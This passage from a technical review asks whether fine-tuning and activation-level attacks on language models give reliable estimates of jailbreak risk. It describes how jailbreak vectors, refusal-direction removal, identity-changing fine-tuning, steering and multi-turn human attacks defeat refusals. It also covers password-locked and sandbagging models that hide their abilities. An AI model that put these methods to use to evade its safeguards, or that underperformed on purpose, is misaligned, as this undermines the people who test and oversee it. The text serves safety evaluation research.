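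Without the limit, the search found settings that made Qwen3-8B look more harmful but cut its MMLU-Pro score to 18 percent. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so this score is not far above guessing. A badly damaged model can still produce text that StrongREJECT's judge rates as specific and convincing, but it is unlikely to give instructions that work.

This failure happens only in the test, like the one that appeared in light-emitting diodes at the harshest combination of heat and current. Prompts don't alter a model's weights, so they can't cause this kind of damage, and a tester who counts it will overestimate what prompts can do. The engineers who tested the diodes left the harshest group out of their analysis, and the 10 percent limit has much the same effect.

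Setting the limit requires a judgement about how much loss of ability an attacker would accept. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a loss of 20 percent, harmfulness scores rose further, with large jumps for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Somebody who wants help with one narrow task may not care if the model does worse on history and law. But damage to one broad ability usually comes with damage to others. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10 percent, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions fell by as much in 79 to 89 percent of cases.

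The limit works less well for models that are already weak. Hossain and colleagues measured MMLU-Pro scores on 560 questions. The TAR model scored 18 percent before any attack, so the limit allowed it to lose less than two percentage points, about the same as the standard error of the score. The limit also does not count damage from the defence itself. TAR lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model, but it also scored far lower on MMLU-Pro than the undefended model, which scored about 45 percent. TAR's score was low partly because 22 percent of its answers did not name a letter. When another language model graded the answers by their content, TAR still scored only 24 percent.

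### Eliciting knowledge and teaching it

Fine-tuning can also teach a model something dangerous without damaging it. With an open-weight model, this is part of the threat, because attackers can fine-tune the model too. OpenAI tested its own open-weight model this way in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). But if attackers can only write prompts, abilities that a tester added by fine-tuning are not evidence of what those attackers could get the original model to do.

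The surest way to separate the two is to start with a model whose hidden abilities are known. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For coding, they trained a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters to answer like the much smaller Pythia-1B unless the prompt contained the password. Then they fine-tuned it without the password to see how much of its ability came back.

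Testers don't know what the best prompt would achieve with an ordinary model, but they have a good idea with a password-locked one, because the password is a prompt that releases the hidden ability. They can therefore use the locked model to check directly whether fine-tuning gives a conservative estimate.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. One example can't teach a model to program, so fine-tuning must have elicited an ability the model already had. Recovering most of the performance on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a full one. Demonstrations in one subject also unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

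In other cases, fine-tuning recovered less of the model's ability than the password did. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often remained far below their full ability, however many examples they were trained on. A large gap also remained on a task that involved explaining mistakes in code, even with good demonstrations. A test that relied on fine-tuning would therefore have underestimated what a prompt could do. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had used a similar method to look for dangerous abilities in Claude 3, by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their results weaken the conclusions anyone can draw from that test.

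They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations because it rewards the model for correct answers. This worked when the locked model already got some answers right. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a model so poor at the subject that there were few correct answers to reward.

Planted abilities may be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones. Greenblatt and colleagues mostly locked models by fine-tuning them, and later fine-tuning may easily undo such changes. In a toy task, very small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock, but the total number of examples was still small.

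Researchers can also recover a hidden ability without training. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, told four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters to do badly on MMLU. They then switched off some of each model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They picked heads whose activity became less closely tied to that of related heads when the model was underperforming. This recovered more accuracy than switching off random heads did on average. When the models were trying to answer correctly, switching off the chosen heads lowered their accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

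Switching off part of a network can't add facts to it, so this method avoids the problem of teaching the model new facts. But to find which heads to switch off, Niyigaba and colleagues had to compare each model's activity when it was underperforming and when it was answering honestly. A tester who doesn't know how to make a model answer honestly couldn't make that comparison in the same way.

### Testing facts that were not in the fine-tuning data

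Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, test whether unlearning removes real knowledge that nobody had hidden on purpose. They use facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They apply an unlearning method to all of them, then fine-tune the model on 628 and test it on another 157. Since the 628 don't help the model infer the 157, it must have kept that information if it answers the 157 correctly.

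Their definition of removal is strict. Suppose that the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning had truly removed the date, the model's final weights would not be predictably different. In the notation of information theory,

I(weights after unlearning; answer) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about the other. Deeb and Roger can't calculate this directly, so they use a recovery rate:

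recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model.

They measured both accuracies on the 157 test facts after the same fine-tuning. They tried three unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B and three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training, including hazardous topics from WMDP with overlapping questions removed. The recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method that left the rest of the model's knowledge largely intact. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25 percent, fine-tuning still recovered most of the historical dates.

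The recovery rate slightly overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 80 percent and the unlearned one 70.4, the rate is 88 percent. Without the 25 points expected from guessing, the scores are 55 and 45.4, and the rate is about 83 percent, which is still high.

Deeb and Roger also needed to show that the fine-tuning wasn't teaching the test answers. They invented people with random birth years, took a model that had never seen this data, and fine-tuned it on some of the birth years. Its best score on the rest was 31.2 percent, not much above guessing. This control covers only the invented people, so for the other facts the argument depends on how well the researchers chose questions whose answers don't help with one another.

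They then taught a model the birthdays and made it unlearn them. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35 percent. Guessing would give at least 25 percent, so little of the information had survived. Information that a model learns in a short fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than what it learned in its original training. Researchers who plant facts to test unlearning may therefore overestimate how well a method will work on real knowledge.

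A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the information is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, fine-tuning on some facts might not bring back the rest. The design also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because practice on one problem helps with others.

### Models that never learned the material

Testers also need to know what happens when they attack a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove hazardous biology. They used a language model to compile a list of key terms from 24,453 biology documents, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. Their stricter filter removed every flagged document, which was about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. In a milder version,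 a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final training stage and allowed some back in. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, including an unfiltered one for comparison.

They then fine-tuned the models on two passes through the 24,453 biology documents, a total of 305 million tokens over up to 10,000 steps. This took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid representation rerouting but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

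These results help interpret Che and colleagues' finding that a single update on harmless biology undid much of the effect of most unlearning methods. If thousands of training steps on hazardous biology do little for a model that never learned the subject, a single step on harmless text is very unlikely to have taught it. The two studies used different models, but the difference in the amount of training is very large.

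Fine-tuning can also raise a test score without adding the knowledge the test is meant to measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46 percent of WMDP-Bio questions right. A model that had learned only this trick would appear to know 28 percent of the answers, on the usual assumption that a model guesses evenly when it doesn't know. In Che and colleagues' study, internal attacks reached at least 57 percent for seven of the eight methods, so the trick may explain some of that recovery but can't explain all of it.

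To limit such tricks, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that never presents the options side by side and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own. Latent-space attacks on the filtered models worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed on this version. The researchers suspect the attacks exploited a general way of doing well on multiple-choice tests.

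An experiment with false information is a similar reason for caution. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology documents with incorrect content, hoping that training on them would further suppress the real knowledge. The training often raised the filtered models' scores instead. False statements shouldn't teach a model true ones, so the scores probably rose because the models got better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

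Filtering also leaves a gap that testers could miss if they only fine-tune the model and then ask plain questions, because a prompt can supply the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 biology questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding representation rerouting helped, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and the abstract together. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes a related case against treating the absence of information as proof of safety. The danger from supplying information in the prompt may be small, though. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can look up the information may gain little from having a model read it to them.

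### When every model fails

All 21 models in TamperBench scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under their worst attack, even with the limit on how much ability a model could lose. The models with seven or eight billion parameters and no added defence all scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models were no more resistant. With a smaller search, Hossain and colleagues got scores of 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

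Some of the remaining differences have little to do with safety. Across the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average score of 0.76, and the much larger Qwen3-8B-Base had 0.84. The two models refused about equally often, but the smaller model's answers were less specific and less convincing. Ranking models by these scores would therefore tend to favour the least capable ones.

The maximum StrongREJECT score is 1, so prompts have little room to score higher than this. These scores are fairly reliable as upper estimates, but a developer can't use them to decide which model is safe to serve. In the earlier example, failing the internal test raised the chance that a model was vulnerable only from 50 to 56 percent, and if every model fails, the chance stays at 50 percent.

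Engineers avoid this by testing at several levels of stress, as they did with the generator insulation. Testers of language models can similarly measure how often an attack succeeds at different levels of effort. Suppose they get these scores for two models:

| Fine-tuning steps | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

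It takes more than one row to see that Model A is safer against someone who stops at 100 steps, while Model B is safer against someone who stops at 1,000. At 10,000 steps the models look the same.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, turn such a curve into one number. They fine-tune each model for 500 steps, measure it every 100, and calculate

resistance at step t = (1 − accuracy on WMDP-Bio) × average accuracy on general tests.

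A model's final score is the area under this curve. Because the two parts are multiplied, a model can't make up for lost ability by being very ignorant of biology. TAR came last of 11 models, with a score of 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. Over the run, TAR got about 8 percent of the hazardous questions right. Random guessing would get 25 percent, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers, as it sometimes did in TamperBench.

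A single number makes models easy to rank, but it would hide the crossover between Models A and B. Small differences in score also mean little. For example, a Llama 3 model defended with latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and an undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. Dahlgren and Muhamed used only 100 questions per benchmark, so each accuracy has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

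They also found that models sometimes recover for a while during fine-tuning instead of getting steadily worse. An attacker could keep the most harmful version, just as Schwinn and colleagues' attacker could keep an earlier set of vectors. The curve should therefore show the attacker's best result so far at each level of effort. Otherwise, readers may conclude that more effort makes an attacker less dangerous.

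The number of fine-tuning steps may not be what limits an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can almost certainly run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Good training data may be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and producing truly dangerous material would take more expertise.

Qi and colleagues point to how some safes are certified. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable rating for a model would have to state the attacker's data, computing budget, methods and number of attempts.

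An effort curve for fine-tuning directly describes only attackers who can fine-tune the model. The developer of a closed model can use the curve to compare versions only if versions that take more fine-tuning to break also take more work to jailbreak with prompts. This is more likely if both kinds of attack exploit the same weakness.

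## Whether prompts and internal attacks exploit the same weakness

A fine-tuned model and a jailbroken one may give equally harmful answers for different reasons, so testers can't tell from success rates alone whether the two attacks exploit the same weakness. They need to compare what failed inside each model, much as engineers take apart a chip that failed in an oven test and one that failed in service to see whether the same part broke.

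*No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) divides a refusal into three steps. The model recognises that a request is harmful, begins its answer with a word such as "sorry" or "unfortunately", and then keeps refusing until the end of the answer. An attack can succeed by disrupting any of these steps. If prompts and an internal attack disrupt the same step in the same way, a model that resists the internal attack better should also be harder to jailbreak with prompts. If they disrupt different steps, a developer could strengthen the step that the internal attack disrupts and leave the other as weak as before.

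### Jailbreaks that weaken the same signal

The best-known candidate for a shared weakness is the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in 2024. Internal attacks can remove it, and if jailbreak prompts work by reducing activation along the same direction, both kinds of attack exploit at least one common weakness.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) looked for a mechanism that different jailbreaks share. In the 2024 preprint, they tried 25 types of jailbreak on four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well, they measured a middle layer's activations at the end of each request, with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the differences to get that type's "jailbreak vector".

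These vectors pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost always have a similarity close to 0.

Ball and colleagues then took requests on which a jailbreak had worked and subtracted each vector in turn while the model ran. The average success rate fell from 100 percent to between 0 and 14 percent, depending on the vector and the model, even though most of the jailbreaks were of a different type from the one used to build the vector. Subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered the rate only to between 57 and 71 percent. The vector built from GCG, an attack whose strings look like nonsense to people, blocked every jailbreak in the three models for which the researchers built one.

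Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests had the opposite effect. The models then gave harmful answers 27 to 93 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 19 percent for a random vector. This result is the most relevant to internal attacks because it means a latent-space attack built from a prompt's average effect can often do what the prompt did.

The blocking result is weaker evidence than it looks. Subtracting a jailbreak vector moves the activations back towards those of a plain harmful request, which the model refuses. Pushing activations towards refusal makes the model refuse even harmless requests, so it could also stop jailbreaks that have little in common.

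To see what the vectors shared, Ball and colleagues extracted a "harmfulness direction" much as Arditi and colleagues had extracted theirs. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks made the activations at the end of the request less similar to this direction. But the size of the drop in similarity didn't predict how well a jailbreak worked. The two types that caused the largest drops were not the most successful, and one type succeeded 97 percent of the time on Qwen 14B with a fairly small drop. In MPT 7B, the drops were much smaller than in the other models. Making a request seem less harmful is therefore probably a common way to jailbreak a model, but not the only one.

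### Steering that makes prompts work better

Researchers can also look for a shared weakness by altering a model's activations and measuring whether jailbreak prompts become more effective. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) did this with six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered the models with vectors for traits that have no obvious connection to refusal, such as openness and sycophancy, and tested them with two simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the jailbreaks' success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

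Each vector's effect on jailbreak success depended on how far the vector overlapped with the refusal direction. In five of the six models, this overlap accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation in the vectors' effects on one of the templates. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a cosine similarity lower by 0.1 went with an extra 12.5 percentage points of jailbreak success per unit of steering strength. Removing the overlapping part of each vector reduced the effect on jailbreaks, so the overlap appears to be a cause and not just a correlate.

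The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, was an exception, with the overlap accounting for only 2 percent of the variation. The sample was also small, at about nine vectors per model, judging by the p-value reported for Qwen2.5-3B. The headline figures come from the template that showed the clearest effect.

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with steering that a developer might add for ordinary reasons. One vector made models more willing to answer harmless questions, and another made them format answers as JSON. The simulated attackers could only send prompts, but automated jailbreaks still became much more successful, with success rates of nearly 99 percent in some cases. The steering moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones and made the models less likely to open with a refusal.

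A simple threshold can explain why the two effects combine. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above 6, and a harmful request normally produces a signal of 10. A prompt that lowers the signal by 3 fails on its own, and so does a steering vector that lowers it by 2. Together they lower it to 5, and the model complies. In this case both attacks exploit the same margin between the normal signal and the threshold.

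But attacks can also help each other without sharing a mechanism. A prompt might make the model less likely to classify a request as harmful, while a steering vector makes it less likely to say "sorry" to requests it does classify as harmful. Comparing success rates with and without steering wouldn't show whether the attacks share a mechanism. Li, Fastowski and colleagues' removal experiment is stronger evidence because it changes only the part of the vector that overlaps with refusal.

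Steering can also weaken refusal in a less orderly way. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) calculated the directions in which a small change to a steering vector most affects a model's output. They took vectors meant to strengthen refusal and kept only the part along these sensitive directions. That part made refusal less likely relative to compliance on 61 to 100 percent of inputs, depending on the model and layer. They attribute this to later layers amplifying small disturbances erratically. In a jailbreaking test, the sensitive directions behaved more like noise than like a control for refusal. A steering attack that succeeds this way may cause a failure that no prompt would cause.

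### Several ways to stop a refusal

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness, at the end of the user's instruction, and for refusal, at the tokens that follow it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Ball and colleagues likewise found that a jailbreak can work well without much reducing the model's perception of harm.

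A single direction also doesn't fully describe refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports sets of up to five perpendicular directions in every model tested. Adding any one of them, or a mixture with positive weights, strengthens refusal. An attack that removes only one direction could therefore leave other mechanisms that produce refusals, and a tester who used only that attack might underestimate what a prompt can do.

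However, several directions do not necessarily mean several independent mechanisms. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features common to all the refusals, plus others that mostly affect their style.

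*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that jailbreaks differ. One co-author, Casper, had suggested that internal attacks and rare prompts might activate the same circuitry. The researchers applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests and recorded the activations of five models at the end of each prompt. They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict from these activations whether a jailbreak will succeed. The probes were right at least 70 percent of the time, and over 80 percent for three of the models, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

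The probes did much worse on methods they had not seen. The researchers trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each method. Average accuracy was typically under 70 percent, and many probes did worse than guessing. If every jailbreak left the same trace in the activations, the probes should have detected the method left out of training.

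A probe can fail for other reasons, though. It may learn to recognise the wording of the methods in its training data, even if all the methods work through the same mechanism. Probes also had few successes to learn from in some models. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best method succeeded on 14 percent of requests (42 out of 300), and half of the methods succeeded on no more than 2 percent.

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to alter activations directly. The changes made the models more or less likely to comply, as intended, and probes that could learn curved boundaries worked better than those limited to straight ones. So the probes had found features that influence behaviour, even if those features were specific to certain jailbreaks.

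Kirch and colleagues' results may conflict with Ball and colleagues' less than they seem to. The exception in Kirch and colleagues' study was a Mistral model, where probes transferred better to new methods. The researchers describe it as lacking safety fine-tuning, and one jailbreak worked on it more than 90 percent of the time. Ball and colleagues' models were similarly easy to break, with several jailbreaks succeeding on over 80 percent of requests. Perhaps most jailbreaks exploit the same weakness in a poorly defended model, and better safety training removes it but leaves a variety of others that are harder to exploit. Nobody appears to have tested this by repeating both experiments on one model before and after safety training. If this explanation is right, evidence of a shared mechanism in older models applies less to well-defended ones.

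### Two fine-tuning attacks that break different steps

Internal attacks also differ from one another. Leong and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat, each with only ten examples. One used harmful requests with harmful answers. The other used examples with nothing explicitly harmful in them, which gave the model a new identity and taught it to begin its answers by introducing itself. Both raised the average harmfulness of the model's answers from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale, so a tester who saw only the scores would have thought the two attacks equivalent.

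Leong and colleagues then checked how well a probe could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones at each of the 32 layers. In the original model, the probe did this easily from about layer 14 onwards. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, its performance dropped sharply beyond layer 19. After the identity change, its performance stayed almost the same as in the original model. Fine-tuning on harmful answers had stopped information about harm from reaching the upper layers, while the identity change had left that information in place and changed what the model did with it.

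Both attacks made refusal words less likely at the start of an answer, but through different components of the network. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal, both models had trouble continuing to refuse, and the one with the new identity almost always went on to give harmful content.

The comparison covers one older model and doesn't include jailbreak prompts, but testers could use the same probes to compare a fine-tuned model with a jailbroken one. If jailbreak prompts mainly work by getting a model to answer requests it still recognises as harmful, the attack that changed the model's identity may be the better stand-in for them, even though both attacks scored about the same.

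### Why internal attacks rarely work on another model

Text jailbreaks often work on models other than the one they were written for, while internal attacks usually don't. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows that there is a simpler explanation for this difference than the two kinds of attack exploiting different weaknesses.

They consider a network that turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and then computes a score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results:

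f(x) = w · φ(x).

A second network gives exactly the same score as the first for every input but stores its activations in different coordinates. Its activations are Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, where Q is a rotation or reflection. These two changes cancel out when the score is computed, so any prompt that breaks one network also breaks the other.

An internal attack adds a vector δ to the activations. This changes the score by w · δ in the first network and by w · (Qδ), usually a different number, in the second.

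A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the first network has activations (2, 1) and weights (1, 0), so its score is 2. Rotating the coordinates by 90 degrees gives a second network with activations (1, −2) and weights (0, −1), and its score is also 2. Adding (1, 0) to the first network's activations raises its score to 3. Adding the same vector to the second network's activations changes them to (2, −2), but its score stays at 2. If the rotation had been 180 degrees, the attack would have lowered the second network's score to 1.

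For an attack of limited size, the most effective choice is to push the activations in the direction of w. The share of its effect that survives in the second network is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. If Q is random, this share is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average is zero. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is approximately

√(2 / (πH)).

With H = 4,096, a common size for models with seven or eight billion parameters, that is about 1.2 percent. Large effects are extremely unlikely. Gupta and colleagues give a limit on the chance that at least a share t of the effect survives in either direction:

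chance ≤ 2 × exp(−(H − 1) × t² / 2).

For t = 0.1 and H = 4,096, this is less than three in a billion.

Real models differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten image classifiers with the same design and data but different random starting points. Altered images that fooled some of the classifiers usually fooled the others too, but changes to the activations that fooled some mostly didn't fool the others. The researchers then attacked eight language models in embedding space by adding 80 freely chosen vectors, known as a soft prompt, before each request. Soft prompts that worked on one model almost always failed on others whose vectors had the same length.

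But the attacks did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model with three billion parameters: the original model and 12 checkpoints from fine-tuning it on three data sets. Many attacks worked as well on another version as on the one they were made for. The versions' activations had cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. The success of individual soft prompts varied a lot with their random starting point, which Gupta and colleagues say limits their conclusions about language models.

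Testers therefore need to search for embedding-space and latent-space attacks on each model separately. If vectors found on an open model fail on an unrelated closed model, that isn't a sign that the closed model is safe. The exception helps developers, who can start the search on a new version with the attacks that worked on earlier ones and so reduce the search shortfall.

The internal attack's failure to transfer doesn't show that prompts and internal attacks exploit different weaknesses. In the two-dimensional example, a prompt could change the first network's activations from (2, 1) to (3, 1), just as the internal attack did, and the score would rise to 3 for the same reason. In the second network, the same prompt would change the activations from (1, −2) to (1, −3), and the score would again rise to 3. The prompt would transfer and the internal attack wouldn't, even though both fed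 the same activations into the first network's weights.

A refusal direction taken from one model may do nothing in another, but researchers have used the same method to find a working direction in many models. The safeguard works in a similar way across these models, although they store it in different coordinates.

### Hardening a model from the inside

Developers can train a model to withstand internal attacks, then test it with jailbreak prompts it never saw in training. If the model has become harder to jailbreak, the two kinds of attack probably exploit some of the same weaknesses.

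Latent adversarial training makes this repair. At each step, an attacker program searches for a small change to the activations that makes the model behave badly, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite the change. In symbols, the developer looks for weights that minimise

average over examples of [ largest loss when ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ],

where δ is the change to the activations, ε is the largest size allowed, and the loss measures how far the output is from the desired one.

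In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) proposed latent adversarial training as protection against attacks that developers hadn't anticipated, not against people who can alter activations. They tested it on an image classifier with 18 kinds of attack not used in training. It improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to these attacks 68 percent more than training on altered images did. They also tested it on a classifier for violent text, using misleading examples that people had written, and its advantage over training on altered embeddings was only 1.1 percent.

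Training a model to resist one attack can make it more vulnerable to another. Training on altered images made most versions of the image classifier more vulnerable to attacks they had not been trained on. The researchers also planted trojans, hidden triggers that cause a chosen response, in a language model. Both latent adversarial training and adversarial training that altered embeddings made the model respond more strongly to its trigger under some settings.

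In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a more focused version on jailbreaks. Their attacker program looked for changes at four layers that would make the model give a particular harmful answer. The table shows StrongREJECT success rates, in percent, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model in the last column had the same refusal training as the one in the middle column, but with embedding-space and latent-space attacks added.

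| Attack | Original model | More refusal training | Refusal training with internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Supplying the first words of the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples combined with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

More refusal training accounted for most of the improvement on four of the five jailbreaks. But it made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, and adding internal attacks to the training reversed that. The model still answered 99.8 percent of harmless requests, so it hadn't become safer just by refusing more. These results are good evidence that internal attacks and single-turn prompts exploit some of the same weaknesses.

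These results don't show how much of the gain came from the latent-space attacks, since the last column also includes embedding-space attacks. The combined method used nine times as much computation as refusal training, so some of the benefit might have come from the extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues suspected that the judge had counted many failed attacks as successes, so the true success rates could be lower throughout.

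A newer method works on activations without attacking them. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, gave each model pairs of prompts, one a plain harmful request and the other a jailbreak version of it. They trained the model to have the same activations for both just before it starts to answer. The quantity to minimise is

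sum over layers and positions of ‖activation on the jailbreak − original model's activation on the plain request‖².

The positions are typically about six tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. The original model usually refuses the plain request, so a model that treats the jailbreak the same way should refuse the jailbreak too. Shah and colleagues compared this with training on the same pairs to reproduce the original model's answer to the plain request.

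The study tested two defenses, training for consistent activations and training on answers, on five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. For each model, it used reinforcement learning to train an attacker program to find prompts that worked. The attacker succeeded almost every time against undefended models, but almost never against three of the five models trained for consistent activations. Training on answers reduced its success much less reliably, although the two defenses did about equally well on GPT-OSS-20B.

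Shah and colleagues then found a single direction that accounted for much of the training's effect. Adding it to an undefended model's activations made the model refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from a defended model's activations made it comply again. So an internal attack could undo a defence against prompts by reversing a simple change in the activations, which suggests that the attack and the defence act at the same point in the network.

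This is weaker evidence of overlap than the results from latent adversarial training, because the models learned from jailbreak prompts rather than internal attacks. The defence was also less reliable against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model is processing for someone else. The trained attacker still succeeded 37 percent of the time against GPT-OSS-20B, and neither training method protected Gemma-4-E4B.

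### Human attackers and a possible masked failure

The main evidence against relying on this overlap comes from a study of human attackers, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B, including one trained with Sheshadri and colleagues' latent adversarial training. The red-teamers could use only a chat interface. Up to three of them could try each request, with up to 30 minutes each. Two human reviewers and a language model checked the results.

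The table shows the percentage of 240 harmful requests on which each approach succeeded. For the automated attacks, a request counts as a success if any of six methods worked.

| Defence | What it does | Automated attacks | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | Redirects activations on harmful text | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | Trains against changes to activations | 10.0 | 75.4 |
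| DeRTa | Trains the model to refuse partway through an answer | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| Cygnet | Interrupts the model when it detects harmful content | 0.0 | 70.4 |

The automated figure for Cygnet comes from its developers, who may have given the model different instructions, so the last row isn't an exact comparison. The developers also tried an internal attack, in embedding space, which succeeded 7.9 percent of the time. A tester who took that as a conservative estimate would have been too low by more than 60 percentage points, an error that looks serious even allowing for the different test conditions.

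More than 90 percent of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes Crescendo, an automated multi-turn method, as highly effective against RR. Crescendo begins with questions that seem harmless and builds on the model's answers. Neither Ball and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues tested conversations of this kind.

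A weakness in long conversations could be a masked failure mode, like the slower fault that went unnoticed in the chips because heat destroyed them first. A small push to the activations breaks an ordinary model so easily that testers have little reason to look for anything else. If developers then train the model to withstand that push, it passes the same test, but the separate weakness in long conversations remains.

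But other explanations are possible. Sheshadri and colleagues limited the size of the changes to activations during training, and a long conversation may move the activations further in the same direction. In that case, the failure mode would be the same, and the training would have been too weak. They also applied the changes only to the prompt, so the model was never trained to resist them in the middle of its own answer. And the human attackers may have succeeded because they could keep trying and change tactics when something failed, whereas each automated method followed a fixed procedure.

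The table suggests that prompts and internal attacks partly exploit the same weakness. Human attackers beat DeRTa, which works on the model's output, more often than they beat RR or latent adversarial training, which work on activations. The difference between DeRTa and latent adversarial training is 12.5 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance with 240 requests. But different people attacked the different models, and Li, Han and colleagues didn't report how often they could jailbreak the original Llama-3-8B, so it's impossible to tell how much either defence helped against human attackers.

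The red-teamers' comments suggest that the defences had different weaknesses. A tactic several of them relied on against Cygnet was almost useless against latent adversarial training. RR often produced gibberish when certain words came up, so they found ways to avoid those words. Human red-teamers also tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge from a model after RMU unlearning. In a total of 240 hours, they recovered answers to 11 more of the 43 questions (25.6 percentage points) than the six automated attacks combined.

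Other internal attacks might have warned developers. In Che and colleagues' experiments, internal attacks recovered most of the hazardous knowledge after RR, and after RMU with latent adversarial training. A model that withstands small changes to its activations can still fail under fine-tuning, so using several kinds of internal attack makes it less likely that one attack's failure will hide a weakness in the model. In the same study, however, no internal attack reliably exceeded Cascade, the strongest multi-turn method.

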